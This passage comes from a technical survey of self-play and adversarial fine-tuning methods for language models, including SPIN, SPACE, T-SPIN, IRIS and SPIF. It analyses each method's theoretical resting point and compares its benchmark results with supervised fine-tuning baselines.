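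Under all three methods, both correct and incorrect solutions became less diverse in wording, meaning and equations. Results on unfamiliar problems were mixed, so the term "reversal" only partly fits them. After training on GSM8K, models from iterative SFT and the combined method got worse at algebra problems from MATH. Iterative DPO improved overall accuracy on those problems but widened the relative gap between the easiest and hardest ones.

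These results don't show that SPIN reduces diversity, because all three methods reward a model for repeating its own correct solutions, which narrows what it produces. SPIN penalises the model's own responses and uses the same outside demonstrations in every round, so it could preserve more variety. Iterative DPO is the most similar to SPIN of the three because it also draws new negatives each round, but it chooses only incorrect responses, whereas SPIN uses the model's responses whether or not they are correct.

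## Modified self-play methods and whether they keep the same target

Several groups have changed SPIN's loss and report beating SFT by up to four points on ten-test averages, using a quarter of the demonstrations. These results are the best current evidence that self-play can beat SFT. Most of the new methods still have p_data as their only stationary point. T-SPIN, one of the two highest-scoring methods, does not, so its results can't show that self-play is a better way to reach SFT's optimum.

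### SPACE treats demonstrations and samples separately

SPIN applies its logistic loss to the difference between two rewards. SPACE, by Wang and colleagues, applies the loss to each reward on its own, like a classifier that labels every response as real or generated. With one sample per demonstration, its loss is

> L_SPACE(θ) = E[ ℓ( R(y) ) + ℓ( −R(y′) ) ]

where R is the log-ratio reward without a factor λ. Any given response contributes p_data · ℓ(R) + p_t · ℓ(−R) to this average, which is lowest at R = log(p_data / p_t). Since R is also log(p_θ / p_t), the best model is p_data itself.

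One exact iteration of SPACE therefore reaches p_data from any starting model, and a second would change nothing. Later iterations can help only because real training uses finite data and stops early. SPACE also doesn't push the model past the target. In the two-response example, where demonstrators choose A 70% of the time, SPACE's gradient is zero when the model also chooses A 70% of the time, whereas SPIN's is still strong there at λ = 0.1.

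SPACE also stays close to SFT in its gradients. With one sample per demonstration, the expected gradient of its first update is half that of SFT, as in Goodfellow's analysis of noise-contrastive estimation, the technique SPACE is built on. With μ samples per demonstration, the fraction is μ/(1 + μ). As μ grows without limit, SPACE's expected gradient approaches the SFT gradient throughout training, because the samples' contribution averages out to zero.

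The main practical difference from SFT may be how quickly SPACE reduces a demonstration's weight in the gradient. With μ at 1, the weight halves once the demonstration's log-likelihood has risen by 1.1. For a 300-token response, this is an average rise of less than 0.4% in the probability of each token. SFT would keep raising the likelihood of the same demonstration at full weight. SPACE could therefore work as early stopping for each example, which limits memorisation. A new iteration resets all the rewards to zero and lets training continue from there.

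This would explain a result that Wang and colleagues take as evidence that fresh samples help. When they trained Mistral-7B for several epochs on the samples from iteration 0, its scores levelled off below those of iteration 1. But as in SPIN, a new iteration resets the rewards as well as replacing the samples. Running SFT with weights that fall and are restored in the same way would help show which change matters.

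### SPACE compared with SFT

SPACE raised Mistral-7B's average score on ten tests from 48.42 to 52.43 over five iterations, and 3.1 of those 4.0 points came in the first two. Four tests account for 87% of the gain: IFEval rose by 12.3 points, TruthfulQA by 9.2, GSM8K by 8.3 and ARC by 4.9.

On the prompt about the song that a singer dedicated to his grandfather, the iteration 2 model reproduces the demonstration word for word. This need not be memorisation, since the demonstration mostly repeats the question, but it shows that the model had learned the demonstrators' way of answering.

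Wang and colleagues ran SFT on Mistral-7B with 100,000 demonstrations, with 200,000, and with the 200,000 duplicated. SFT levelled off, and two iterations of SPACE with 50,000 demonstrations did better than all three runs. They did not run SFT on 50,000, so they did not compare the two methods on equal amounts of data, and they report the SFT scores only in a plot.

The T-SPIN paper does print scores for SFT on 200,000 demonstrations from the same two starting models. These are the averages over the eight tests that the two papers share:

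| Starting model | Before training | SPACE, two iterations | SPACE, five iterations | SFT on 200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 47.6 | 50.1 | 50.8 | 49.6 |
| Zephyr | 43.1 | 46.0 | 47.1 | 47.2 |

SPACE beats SFT by about a point on Mistral-7B, but on Zephyr it needs all five iterations to match SFT. Matching SFT with a quarter of the demonstrations is useful when demonstrations are scarce, but it is a weaker claim than beating SFT.

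Wang and colleagues also tried more samples per demonstration on Mistral-7B. After one iteration, the average score was 50.18 with one sample, 51.25 with three and 51.06 with seven. By the third iteration, all three averages were within 0.1 points. Adding samples moves the method towards SFT, and this did not hurt the scores. However, seven samples are far from the limit at which the two methods coincide, and the extra samples also meant more training.

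### T-SPIN aims at a flatter distribution

T-SPIN, the method that Wang and colleagues introduced in *Triplets Better Than Pairs*, makes two changes to SPIN. It drops the reference model, so a response's score is its log-likelihood instead of the change in its log-likelihood. It also adds a third response to each prompt, y₀, which the starting model p₀ generated before any self-play. The loss is

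> L_T-SPIN(θ) = E[ ℓ( α·log p_θ(y | x) − α·log p_θ(y′ | x) ) + β·ℓ( α·log p_θ(y′ | x) − α·log p_θ(y₀ | x) ) ]

The first term ranks the demonstration above the latest model's response, and the second, historical term ranks the latest model's response above the starting model's. Wang and colleagues set α to 1. They set β to 0 in iteration 0, when the latest model is the starting model, and to 0.1 afterwards.

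Without the historical term, the exact next model follows from the derivation that gives SPIN's. The logistic loss is lowest when the score of each response is log(p_data / p_t), plus a term that depends only on the prompt. In T-SPIN the score is α · log p_θ, so

> p_{t+1} ∝ ( p_data / p_t )^(1/α)

SPIN's formula has an extra factor of p_t in front, which comes from the reference model. A model that this update leaves unchanged must satisfy p ∝ (p_data / p)^(1/α), and solving for p gives

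> p ∝ p_data^( 1/(1+α) )

At α = 1, this is the square root of p_data, rescaled to sum to one. It is flatter than p_data because square roots bring large and small probabilities closer together. In the two-response example, the resting point is a model that answers A 60% of the time, compared with 70% for the demonstrators. Training would push a model that already matched the demonstrators towards 60%.

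The flattening is severe for long responses. If the tokens of a response were independent of each other, taking the square root of the response's probability would be the same as sampling every token at a temperature of 2, which usually makes a language model incoherent. T-SPIN's published samples are fluent, so the actual run was far from its theoretical equilibrium. For example, when asked to write a thank-you card to an organisation, the starting model lists ten questions about the organisation, but by iteration 2 T-SPIN produces a polite letter much like the demonstration.

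Exact iterations would not reach that point anyway. At α = 1, the first iteration gives p_data / p_t, and the second divides p_data by that result, which brings back the starting model, p_t. Below 1, the oscillations grow with each iteration. Yet Wang and colleagues tried α from 0.1 to 1 and found little difference in the scores, another sign that training stops long before the exact minimum.

The theoretical appendix of the T-SPIN paper does not contradict this derivation. It derives the opponent's best reply to a given scoring function and the gradient of the loss, but it has no theorem about where the iterations converge. (Its formula for the logistic gradient has a sign error that would give the most weight to pairs the model already ranks correctly, though the error would not affect software that computes gradients automatically.) The target changes because T-SPIN changes the opponent's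 objective. SPIN penalises the opponent for moving away from p_t, while T-SPIN rewards it for high entropy, which amounts to penalising it for moving away from a uniform distribution.

### What the historical term changes

The historical term does not restore p_data as the target. With more than two possible responses, the two terms generally can't both have their ideal scores, so there is no simple formula for the next model. With two responses, the resting point is easy to calculate. If the starting model answers A 60% of the time and β is 0.1, the resting point moves only from 60.4% to 59.9%. If the starting model answers A 30% of the time, the resting point is 61.5%. T-SPIN's target therefore depends on the starting model, unlike the targets of SFT and SPIN.

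The term does make the iterations steadier. In the example with a starting probability of 60%, exact iterations near the resting point swing back and forth by the same amount without the term. With it, each swing is about 80% as large as the one before, so the model slowly settles. This gives some support to Wang and colleagues' claim that old responses stabilise training, though they give a different reason, that the loss would otherwise become constant.

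Their ablation on Zephyr agrees. The average of ten tests after each iteration was:

| | Iter. 0 | Iter. 1 | Iter. 2 | Iter. 3 | Iter. 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-SPIN | 39.75 | 42.56 | 42.79 | 43.23 | 43.47 |
| Without the historical term | 39.75 | 39.45 | 41.63 | 41.64 | 41.79 |

At iteration 1, the term adds 3.1 points, 88% of which comes from GSM8K and IFEval. Without the term, GSM8K falls from 36.20 to 29.89 and then rises to 38.95.

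In another test, Wang and colleagues kept all three responses but restored the reference model. T-SPIN scored higher than this version at every iteration. Dropping the reference model therefore seems to help, and this is the change that moves the point where training settles away from p_data.

The effect appears from the first update. SPIN starts every pair with the same weight, but T-SPIN at α = 1 gives almost all the weight to pairs in which the model assigns a higher likelihood to its own response than to the demonstration. For long responses, whose log-likelihoods often differ by tens of units, this is nearly the same as training only on those pairs. In the two-response example, T-SPIN's first update towards A is less than a tenth the size of SPIN's. The benefit may well come from this selection of pairs, but nobody has tested SFT with the same selection.

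### T-SPIN compared with SFT

T-SPIN has the clearest published equal-data result. On Zephyr with 50,000 demonstrations, it averaged 42.56 after two iterations, compared with 40.65 for two epochs of SFT. The 1.9-point lead is slightly larger than the 1.6-point difference between two runs of SPIN on Mistral-7B at the same iteration, so it is probably real. However, one run of each method is too few to establish its size.

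T-SPIN was 0.9 points behind SFT after one iteration and overtook it only later. Without the historical term, it was still 1.2 points behind after two iterations.

T-SPIN finished with an average score of 43.47 on Zephyr, compared with 42.01 for SFT on 200,000 demonstrations. IFEval accounts for 81% of this lead. On the other nine tests, T-SPIN finished an average of 0.3 points ahead, after being 0.2 points behind at two iterations. On Mistral-7B, it overtook SFT only in the fourth of its five iterations and finished at 45.02, compared with 44.17 for SFT.

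The improvement of almost 12 points on IFEval is worthwhile, but it is a gain in only one skill. Ordinary SFT also raised Zephyr's IFEval score, from 2.76 to 19.31, and SFT with more epochs or a different learning rate might have raised it further.

### IRIS and its adjustable divergence

IRIS has the highest scores of any method in this group. Liao and colleagues start from the idea that different measures of mismatch suit different stages of training, and build a loss around the Rényi divergence, a family of measures with an adjustable order. Writing q for the order (the paper uses α), the loss is

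> L_IRIS(θ) = −1/(q−1) · log E[ e^( (q−1)·R(y) ) ] + 1/q · log E[ e^( q·R(y′) ) ]

Like SPACE, IRIS has a loss with one term for demonstrations and another for samples. Liao and colleagues prove that p_data minimises this loss for every positive order other than 1, whatever the current model is. One exact iteration of IRIS therefore also reaches p_data, and the choice of order affects only how training gets there.

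In IRIS, the order q determines which examples get the most weight. At q = 3, a demonstration whose reward is 3 points higher than another's gets about 400 times its weight. Training therefore concentrates on the demonstrations whose likelihood has already risen the most, whereas SPACE and SPIN give less weight to examples the model has learned. At q = ½, IRIS favours the demonstrations whose likelihood has risen the least.

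As q approaches 1, all demonstrations get equal weight. The second term becomes the logarithm of the model's total probability, which is zero because the total is always 1, leaving only the SFT loss. Liao and colleagues derive this in their appendix but assign SPIN to the same case. SPIN matches it only in the first update of an iteration, because later updates also push the model away from the previous one.

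They tested several ways of choosing the order on Zephyr:

| Order | After one iteration | After two | Best of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0.5 | 40.21 | 41.08 | 41.67 |
| Fixed at 1.5 | 41.17 | 42.46 | 43.14 |
| Fixed at 2 | 41.58 | 42.73 | 42.86 |
| Falling on a set schedule | 41.36 | 42.89 | 43.92 |
| Adjusted to the reward gap | 40.90 | 43.12 | 44.57 |

The table lacks the baseline needed here, a run with an order of 1, which would be SFT on the same 50,000 demonstrations with the same optimiser and learning rate as IRIS. If scores change smoothly with the order, that run would score between 41.7 and 43.1. IRIS would still be ahead, but by much less than its lead over the published SFT scores for 50,000 demonstrations.

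The adaptive schedule is also hard to interpret. Liao and colleagues set the order to 1 plus half the gap between the average rewards of demonstrations and samples at the start of each iteration, and keep it between 0.5 and 3. But the model still equals its reference then, so all rewards are zero and the formula gives 1. They instead report orders of 3.0, 1.7, 1.4, 1.1 and 0.7 for Zephyr's five iterations. The calculation they used must differ from the published one, and anyone reproducing the best result would have to guess how.

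The samples also differ slightly from those the theory assumes, because Liao and colleagues drew them at a temperature of 0.7 and left out the least likely tokens. In the two-response example, the lower temperature moves the resting point from 70% to about 64%.

The IRIS paper's headline claim about data is that IRIS with 26,000 demonstrations beats SFT with 200,000. IRIS averaged 42.53 after two iterations, and SFT averaged 41.99. Repeated runs can differ by much more than this half-point gap, so it would be fairer to say that IRIS did about as well with an eighth of the data. With 50,000 demonstrations, IRIS averaged 43.12 after two iterations and 44.57 after five, and this lead is harder to attribute to chance.

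As with SPACE, extra epochs at iteration 0 did not match iteration 1. But five epochs on the starting model's samples raised IRIS to about 42.1, level with SFT on 200,000 demonstrations. Nearly four-fifths of the improvement seen after iteration 1 therefore did not require samples from an improved model.

Liao and colleagues also compared the other methods, each run with 50,000 demonstrations, with SFT on 200,000. Each pair of numbers gives the average after two iterations and the average at the best iteration.

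| Starting model | SFT | SPACE | T-SPIN | SPIF | IRIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr | 41.99 | 41.48 / 42.40 | 42.51 / 43.56 | 41.69 / 42.40 | 43.12 / 44.57 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 52.19 | 53.28 / 54.52 | 54.03 / 55.73 | 53.34 / 54.21 | 54.49 / 56.18 |

On Qwen, IRIS beats SFT on all ten tests, by an average of 4.0 points. IFEval accounts for about a third of that lead, but IRIS is still ahead by an average of 3.0 points on the other nine. No other published comparison shows such a broad advantage over SFT. As with SPIN, though, Qwen's gain on GSM8K probably doesn't come from imitating ChatGPT more closely.

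Liao and colleagues' Zephyr runs of the older methods add little independent support because their scores are suspiciously close to published ones. Their IFEval score for SPACE is within 0.3 points of the SPACE paper's in all five iterations, even though the score rises by more than six points over the run. Their SPIN scores match published ones just as closely.

### SPIF and a comparison over several seeds

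SPIF, by Li and colleagues, replaces the logistic loss with a squared one. It gives the scaled reward of every demonstration a target of 1/c and that of every sample a target of −1/c, where c is a constant:

> L_SPIF(θ) = ½·E[ ( λ·R(y) − 1/c )² ] + ½·E[ ( λ·R(y′) + 1/c )² ] + (ζ/2)·E[ R² ]

The last term, the average squared reward of demonstrations and samples, keeps the model close to its predecessor. Widening the gap between a demonstration's reward and a sample's always lowers SPIN's loss, but SPIF penalises a reward that overshoots its target. In Li and colleagues' runs, the size of SPIF's gradient stayed between about 10 and 100, while SPIN's collapsed.

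SPIF keeps p_data as a fixed point. If p_t equals p_data, demonstrations and samples follow the same distribution, the two targets cancel, and the loss is lowest when every reward is zero. From any other model, SPIF's first update has the same expected direction as SFT's, so SPIF can't stop where SFT would still make progress. Unlike SPACE, it moves only a fraction of the way to p_data in one exact iteration. Close to p_data, and without the last term, that fraction is about 1/(2cλ).

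Li and colleagues compared SPIF, SPACE and SFT on 50,000 UltraChat examples, using five random seeds. These are averages over ARC, MMLU, HellaSwag and Winogrande:

| Model | Before training | SFT | SPACE, three iterations | SPIF, one iteration | SPIF, three iterations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 63.2 | 64.9 | 65.7 | 65.6 | 66.7 |
| Mistral-7B (instruction-following) | 63.2 | 64.3 | 64.8 | 64.4 | 65.5 |
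| Qwen3-14B | 72.9 | 73.3 | 73.6 | 73.4 | 74.0 |

This is the most careful comparison of the group, because it repeats the runs and trains SFT on the same data. After three iterations, SPIF scores 0.7 to 1.8 points higher than SFT. The comparison is also the best outside test of SPACE, whose lead over SFT shrinks to between 0.3 and 0.8 points. After a single iteration, SPACE scores lower than SFT on two of the three models.

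All four tests score supplied answers, so the comparison leaves out GSM8K and IFEval, where modified self-play has gained most. The leads may therefore understate how much these methods improve free-form answers. In Liao and colleagues' wider set of tests, however, SPIF gained less than T-SPIN and IRIS, and its performance declined after the third iteration.

### Regularised SPIN, DRIFT and SGALM

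Alami and colleagues keep SPIN's loss but mix the starting model p₀ into the reference model, making it proportional to p_t^w · p₀^(1−w), with w = 0.95 in their reported runs. If the samples come from p_t, the exact next model is proportional to this reference multiplied by (p_data / p_t)^(1/λ). The updates stop changing the model at a fixed point that is a weighted geometric average of p_data and p₀. This fixed point is close to p_data. In log-odds, it is 0.5% of the way from p_data to p₀ at λ = 0.1 and about 5% at λ = 1.

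They found that with w below 0.8 the model stayed too close to its starting point to improve much. Their MT-Bench charts suggest that mixing in the starting model helps with humanities and science questions, and that drawing negatives from all earlier models, not just the last two, looks promising from the third iteration. When they drew negatives from the mixed reference model itself, results got worse. They ran no SFT baseline, so these results concern only how to improve SPIN.

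According to Liao and colleagues, SPIN puts equal pressure on every token, including those the model already predicts correctly, while DRIFT masks some tokens to concentrate training on errors. Whether DRIFT keeps p_data as its target depends on the mask. In the two-response example, a mask that skipped every token matching the model's most likely choice would remove all the demonstrations of A and leave only those of B. Training would then make A less likely, although the model already produces it too rarely. A mask that skipped only tokens shared by the demonstration and the sample would avoid this problem in the example.

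SGALM runs its adversarial game within one language model, using the model's ability to learn from examples in its prompt. *Self-Generative Adversarial Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) reports a proof that the process converges to the true data distribution, so in principle SGALM has the same target as SFT. Liao and colleagues describe its structure as similar to SPACE's. The SGALM paper also presents the method as a way to produce synthetic training data, and leaves adding noise to improve stability for future work.

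### Keeping the target does not predict the scores

A method's resting point turns out to say little about how well it does in practice.

| Method | Where exact training rests | Average on Zephyr, best iteration |
|---|---|---|
| IRIS | p_data | 44.57 |
| T-SPIN | Flatter than p_data, and dependent on the starting model | 43.47 |
| SPACE | p_data | 42.40 |
| SPIF | p_data | 42.40 |

In the SPACE paper, Wang and colleagues also tested a self-play version of IPO, a preference method that uses a squared loss on the difference between two rewards. This version also has p_data as a fixed point, and its first update has the same expected direction as SFT's. Yet on Mistral-7B, its average score on ten tests never rose more than 0.12 points above the starting 48.42. On Zephyr, the average rose from 44.88 to 46.70 in two iterations, then lost all of that gain in the third.

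Runs of a few thousand small updates end far from any of these resting points, so their results probably depend less on where the resting point is than on how a method weights its examples and how soon it stops learning from each one. SFT can also use example weights and early stopping, so a good score for a modified loss does not by itself show that self-generated negatives are necessary.

### Whether the SFT baselines were strong enough

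The published comparisons mostly give SFT more data and self-play more tuning and computation. Wang and colleagues varied the number of samples for SPACE and the two coefficients of T-SPIN. Liao and colleagues tried several values for three settings of IRIS and five ways of choosing the order. They judged these settings by the same benchmark averages they used to compare the methods, which favours the tuned method, though probably only slightly, since four values of one IRIS setting gave averages within 0.5 points of each other.

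For SFT, the three papers vary only the amount of data, apart from the duplicated set in the SPACE paper. They report no search over learning rates, numbers of epochs or regularisation. In the mathematics experiments by Limozin and colleagues, a better learning rate and batch size raised SFT's score by several points. A gain of two points would erase T-SPIN's lead over SFT on Zephyr when both use the same amount of data, and most of SPIF's leads.

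The methods also use different amounts of computation. On eight H100 GPUs, each SPACE iteration takes 0.83 hours to generate samples and 3.20 hours to train, so five iterations take about 20 hours. An iteration takes 11.3 hours with three samples per demonstration and 18.4 hours with seven. Five iterations of IRIS take 20.2 hours on Zephyr and 8.7 hours on the smaller Qwen model. T-SPIN trains on three responses per prompt but needs no reference model, so Wang and colleagues expect its total computation to be only slightly higher than SPIN's.

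The papers don't give training times for SFT, but they can be roughly estimated. Computing gradients for a response takes about three times as much work as computing its likelihood alone. For each demonstration, SPACE computes gradients for two responses and the likelihoods of the same two under the reference model, which is about as much work as 8 likelihood computations, compared with 3 for SFT. Two epochs of SFT on 50,000 demonstrations should therefore take about 1.2 hours on the same machine, and two epochs on 200,000 about 4.8 hours if the responses are equally long.

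By this estimate, two iterations of SPACE take almost seven times as much computation as SFT on the same demonstrations, and five iterations take about as much as 16 complete SFT runs. A fair test would use the same amount of computation to try SFT with different learning rates, numbers of epochs and forms of regularisation, and choose among them using separate validation data. Self-play might still be the better choice when demonstrations are expensive and computation is cheap. But the existing comparisons don't show how much of its lead would remain against an SFT model tuned with that much computation.

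## Other methods that learn from demonstrations with the model's own samples

SPIN is one of several methods that use only demonstrations and are meant to beat SFT by comparing the demonstrations with the model's own text. Most score higher than SFT on the same demonstrations, often by only a point or two. But some of the gains don't depend on the model's own samples, and others might disappear if researchers sampled from the SFT model at a lower temperature.

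### Inferring a reward from the demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) looks for a reward function under which the demonstrations score higher than the alternatives, then trains the model to maximise that reward. According to *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, a model trained this way can depart from the demonstrations and still follow the intent behind them.

Adversarial imitation trains a reward learner and the model against each other. The reward learner is trained to distinguish demonstrations from the model's current responses, while the model learns to write responses that the reward learner scores highly. As the model improves, the reward learner has to find new differences, until ideally none are left. Li and colleagues, who proposed SPIF, place self-play fine-tuning (SPIN) in this family, although SPIN has no separate reward learner.

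Both approaches can produce the same model as SFT. As in SPIN's two-player game, the best model for a reward r is proportional to p₀ · exp(r/β), where p₀ is the reference model and β corresponds to λ. If r can be any function, every distribution is the best model for some reward, so choosing the reward that makes the demonstrations most likely is the same as maximising their likelihood directly. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) shows that, under standard assumptions, token-level SFT is equivalent to a reduced form of IQ-Learn, an established IRL method. Any advantage over SFT must therefore come from restricting the reward or from the way training approximates the objective.

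### Sampling more often than SPIN

Li, Li and colleagues (2024), a different group from the one behind SPIF, derive a method called IRFT from this formulation in *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data*. IRFT contrasts the demonstrations with the model's own samples. If new samples are drawn at every update, its expected gradient is the same as SFT's, as in SPIN's first update.

In practice, IRFT samples less often and uses SPIN's logistic loss. Li and colleagues describe SPIN as the special case in which the model generates responses only once. They recommend sampling about five times in the same two epochs and present this as an improvement on SPIN. But if the reference model changes along with the samples, more frequent sampling should make the method behave more like SFT.

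They trained Pythia-1.4B, a small open model, and Zephyr on 50,000 UltraChat examples. These are the averages over the six leaderboard tests:

| Method | Rounds of sampling | Epochs | Pythia-1.4B | Zephyr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | 37.27 | 59.48 |
| SFT | 0 | 2 | 37.27 | Not reported |
| SPIN | 1 | 2 | 37.35 | 60.32 |
| IRFT | 5 | 2 | 37.36 | 60.71 |
| IRFT | 8 | 2 | 37.43 | 59.85 |
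| SPIN | 2 | 4 | 37.18 | 61.02 |
| IRFT | 10 | 4 | 37.69 | 61.03 |
| IRFT | 16 | 4 | 38.02 | 60.25 |

(The paper prints 37.57 for the last Pythia run, but its six scores average 38.02.)

On Pythia, all the two-epoch runs practically tied with SFT, scoring within 0.2 points of it. The longer IRFT runs did slightly better, but there is no four-epoch SFT run to compare them with. On Zephyr, ten rounds of sampling did no better than SPIN's two. Li and colleagues left out SFT there because Chen and colleagues had found that more SFT lowered Zephyr's scores. The T-SPIN paper later contradicted this finding.

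The Zephyr results also provide another re-run of SPIN, in which two iterations produced a gain of 1.5 points, compared with 4.0 in the original experiments. The scoring must have differed, since Zephyr started at 74.83 on ARC in the re-run and at about 60 in the original.

The same paper tests RFT, a version with a separate reward model. The researchers trained Pythia-1.4B with SFT on 160,000 preferred responses from a dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness. They then used an outside reward model to pick the 10,000 best responses and trained further on those with either SFT or RFT. RFT scored higher on the same outside reward model. This result fits the theory of Swamy and colleagues that a separate reward model can help when judging responses is easier than writing them, but it comes from only one small model and one automatic judge.

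Li and colleagues also argue that IRL is less extreme than SFT. In their example, a prompt has three equally likely responses, and only one appears in the data. SFT gives that response a probability of 100%, while IRL with a reward capped at 2β gives it 79% and leaves the rest to the other two. The cap causes this difference, and limiting how far SFT can move from the starting model would have the same effect.

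### A gain that needs no samples

Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, rewrite IQ-Learn as SFT with an added penalty. Let s be the text so far, a the next token and s′ the text with that token added. With c for the weight of the penalty (the paper uses λ), the loss is

> L = E[ −log p_θ(a | s) + c · ( v(s) + log p_θ(a | s) − γ · v(s′) )² ]

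Here v estimates the value of continuing from a given text, and γ discounts later tokens. The average runs over demonstrations only. When c = 0, the loss equals the SFT loss.

The bracketed term is the reward the model implicitly assigns to a token, so the penalty keeps these rewards small. At γ = 1, the rewards along a response add up to its log-likelihood plus a constant for the prompt. The penalty therefore pushes the model towards giving all demonstrated responses the same probability, which makes the target flatter than p_data. In the two-response example, where demonstrators choose A 70% of the time, the best model chooses it 67% of the time at c = 0.1 and 61% at c = 0.5.

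Wulfmeier and colleagues fine-tuned T5 models with 250 million to 3 billion parameters, and a small PaLM 2 model, on mathematics, summarisation and translation. Compared with SFT, IQ-Learn improved task performance slightly and diversity more, with diversity measured by how much a model's outputs resemble one another. A flatter target could explain some of that diversity, but when they added an entropy bonus to SFT, task performance dropped sharply as the bonus grew.

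The paper's most detailed numbers are for English-to-German translation, scored with BLEU, which measures word overlap with reference translations. On the test set, SFT scored 32.34, and the IQ-Learn setting that did best on separate development data scored 34.63, a gain of 2.3 points.

Adding the model's own samples to the penalty did not improve on this. With 10% and 20% samples mixed in, the best settings on the development data scored 34.50 and 34.54, respectively. On GSM8K, samples barely raised the accuracy of the smallest T5 model but clearly made its answers more diverse. Sampling also slowed training. For the largest T5 model, generating a batch took 1.8 seconds, on top of 1.4 seconds for the update.

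A toy experiment suggests why the model's own samples helped so little. An agent had to reach a goal despite occasional slips. Training on its own attempts raised its success rate by more than 11% when it could return from a mistake, but made no clear difference when it couldn't, which is similar to the situation of a language model that cannot delete its text.

IQ-Learn's gains over SFT were larger with less data and longer outputs. On the smallest summarisation set, SFT overfitted badly while IQ-Learn did not. At least part of IQ-Learn's advantage therefore comes from limiting memorisation, which does not require the model's own samples.

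### An objective that equals SFT when computed exactly

Guo, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Discriminative Finetuning of Generative Large Language Models*, propose DFT, which raises the likelihood of the demonstration while lowering a total over all possible responses:

> L_DFT = −log p_θ(y | x) + τ · log Σ_y′ p_θ(y′ | x)^(1/τ)

The DFT paper tried three values of τ and chose 1 for DFT in both of its main experiments. At τ = 1, the sum in DFT's loss is the total probability of all responses, which is always 1, so its logarithm is zero and only the SFT loss remains. With this setting, DFT can differ from SFT only because of errors in estimating the sum.

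Guo and colleagues estimate it from a few sampled responses per prompt and smooth the estimate with a running average that starts at 1, the correct value. If the sampled responses become very unlikely, the running average stays well above their contribution, and training puts less and less pressure on their probability. Without the running average, that pressure stays at full strength, and DFT's average score fell from 62.84 to 52.45, far below SFT's.

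The main comparison used Mistral-7B and the roughly 61,000 preferred responses from UltraFeedback. Each method below ran for two epochs with a learning rate chosen from the same four values, so the methods were better tuned than in most equal-data comparisons.

| Method | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | IFEval | Average of seven tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 50.04 | 45.26 | 49.72 | 61.79 |
| SPIN | 49.91 | 46.02 | 23.11 | 57.80 |
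| DFT | 52.23 | 48.22 | 51.20 | 62.84 |

DFT leads SFT by 1.1 points. SPIN trails SFT by 4.0 points, almost entirely because of IFEval, and by only 0.2 on the other six tests. Unlike the original SPIN, this version ran for one round and used negatives from Mistral-7B instructed to be "an unhelpful assistant". These responses don't come from the model's ordinary distribution, so the first update no longer points in the same average direction as SFT's.

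The TruthfulQA scores are more informative, because SFT on UltraChat had not matched SPIN's gain on that test. Here SFT reaches 50.04, level with SPIN and well above the 42.62 that Wang and colleagues measured for Mistral-7B before fine-tuning. SFT can therefore raise this score considerably with suitable demonstrations and a low learning rate. But 50.04 is still below the 55 to 58 that the original SPIN models reached from Zephyr, and Xiao and colleagues found that SPIN did far better than SFT on UltraFeedback, so it remains unclear whether SFT can match SPIN.

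Guo and colleagues also used DFT to train Mistral-7B on 395,000 mathematics examples. The resulting model scored 79.15 on GSM8K and 28.34 on MATH, compared with 77.7 and 28.2 for a published SFT model.

### Tuning the SFT model's temperature

A similar comparison misled researchers in the late 2010s, when several groups reported that adversarially trained text generators produced better samples than likelihood-trained ones. In *Language GANs Falling Short*, Caccia, Larochelle and colleagues (2018) suspected that the adversarial models were simply less varied. Lowering the sampling temperature has a similar effect without new training.

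In one standard test, a small network with known probabilities supplied the training data, so its own likelihoods could measure the quality of generated text. Lower scores are better:

| Model | Quality score |
|---|---|
| SeqGAN | 8.74 |
| LeakGAN | 7.04 |
| Best published adversarial model in the comparison | 6.91 |
| Likelihood training, temperature 1 | 9.40 |
| Likelihood training, temperature 0.4 | 5.50 |
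| Likelihood training, temperature 0.001 | 4.58 |

The likelihood-trained model looks worst at temperature 1 but beats every adversarial model at 0.4. Quality alone is a bad measure, because a model at the temperature in the last row just repeats one sentence. Caccia and colleagues varied the temperature and compared quality at equal diversity. Likelihood training beat nearly all the adversarial methods across the whole range and tied with one on the synthetic data. On news text at temperature 0.8, it produced better and more varied sentences than LeakGAN.

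Caccia and colleagues tuned the likelihood baseline less than their own adversarial model, running 50 trials to find the best settings for the baseline and 300 for the adversarial model. The best adversarial models had low learning rates and long likelihood pretraining, so they probably stayed close to the likelihood solution. Entropy fell sharply as soon as adversarial training began. *Training language GANs from Scratch* (2019) later reported a model that did slightly better than likelihood training on one combined measure of quality and diversity, but another measure suggested that the model's samples were less diverse.

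These were small models without the broad pretraining of today's language models, so the ranking may not carry over, but comparisons of SPIN with SFT still need to control for temperature. In the two-response example, an SFT model that matches the demonstrators chooses A 70% of the time. At a temperature of 0.5 it chooses A 84% of the time, and a SPIN model that has overshot the demonstrators chooses it 85% of the time. If A is the better answer, SPIN will appear to have improved on SFT, even though lowering the SFT model's temperature would have worked almost as well.

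But temperature can't reproduce everything SPIN does. If demonstrators choose A over B 45% of the time and the model does so 40% of the time, SPIN makes A more common, while a lower temperature makes it rarer. If a gain remained after tuning the temperature, that would be good evidence that SPIN had learned how the demonstrators differ from the model.

The control matters most for free-form tests such as MT-Bench. On MMLU, temperature can't change which answer letter is most likely. Temperature can change a TruthfulQA score, because that score is a share of probability. A temperature of 0.5, applied to whole responses, squares the probability of every answer, which would turn a score of 0.7 on a question into 0.84 and a score of 0.3 into 0.16.

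None of the SPIN studies appears to have tested SFT at several temperatures, but Wulfmeier and colleagues did when they compared it with IQ-Learn on PaLM 2. IQ-Learn kept its lead at low temperatures on all three tasks, although SFT offered an equally good trade-off in part of the lower-accuracy range. This makes their gain more convincing than one measured at a single temperature.

### Newer methods with the same demonstrations

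Researchers have returned to adversarial training with larger models. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Chi, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduces GAD, which trains a separate discriminator alongside the model. The demonstrations were GPT-5-Chat's responses to 200,000 user prompts. SFT ran for three epochs, while GAD ran for one epoch of SFT and two of adversarial training. The researchers searched the same range of learning rates for both.

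GPT-4o gave GAD higher scores on all five models tested, by 0.5 to 1.6 points on new prompts from the same source. The lead was often larger on prompts from other datasets. Human judges also preferred GAD's responses in most comparisons.

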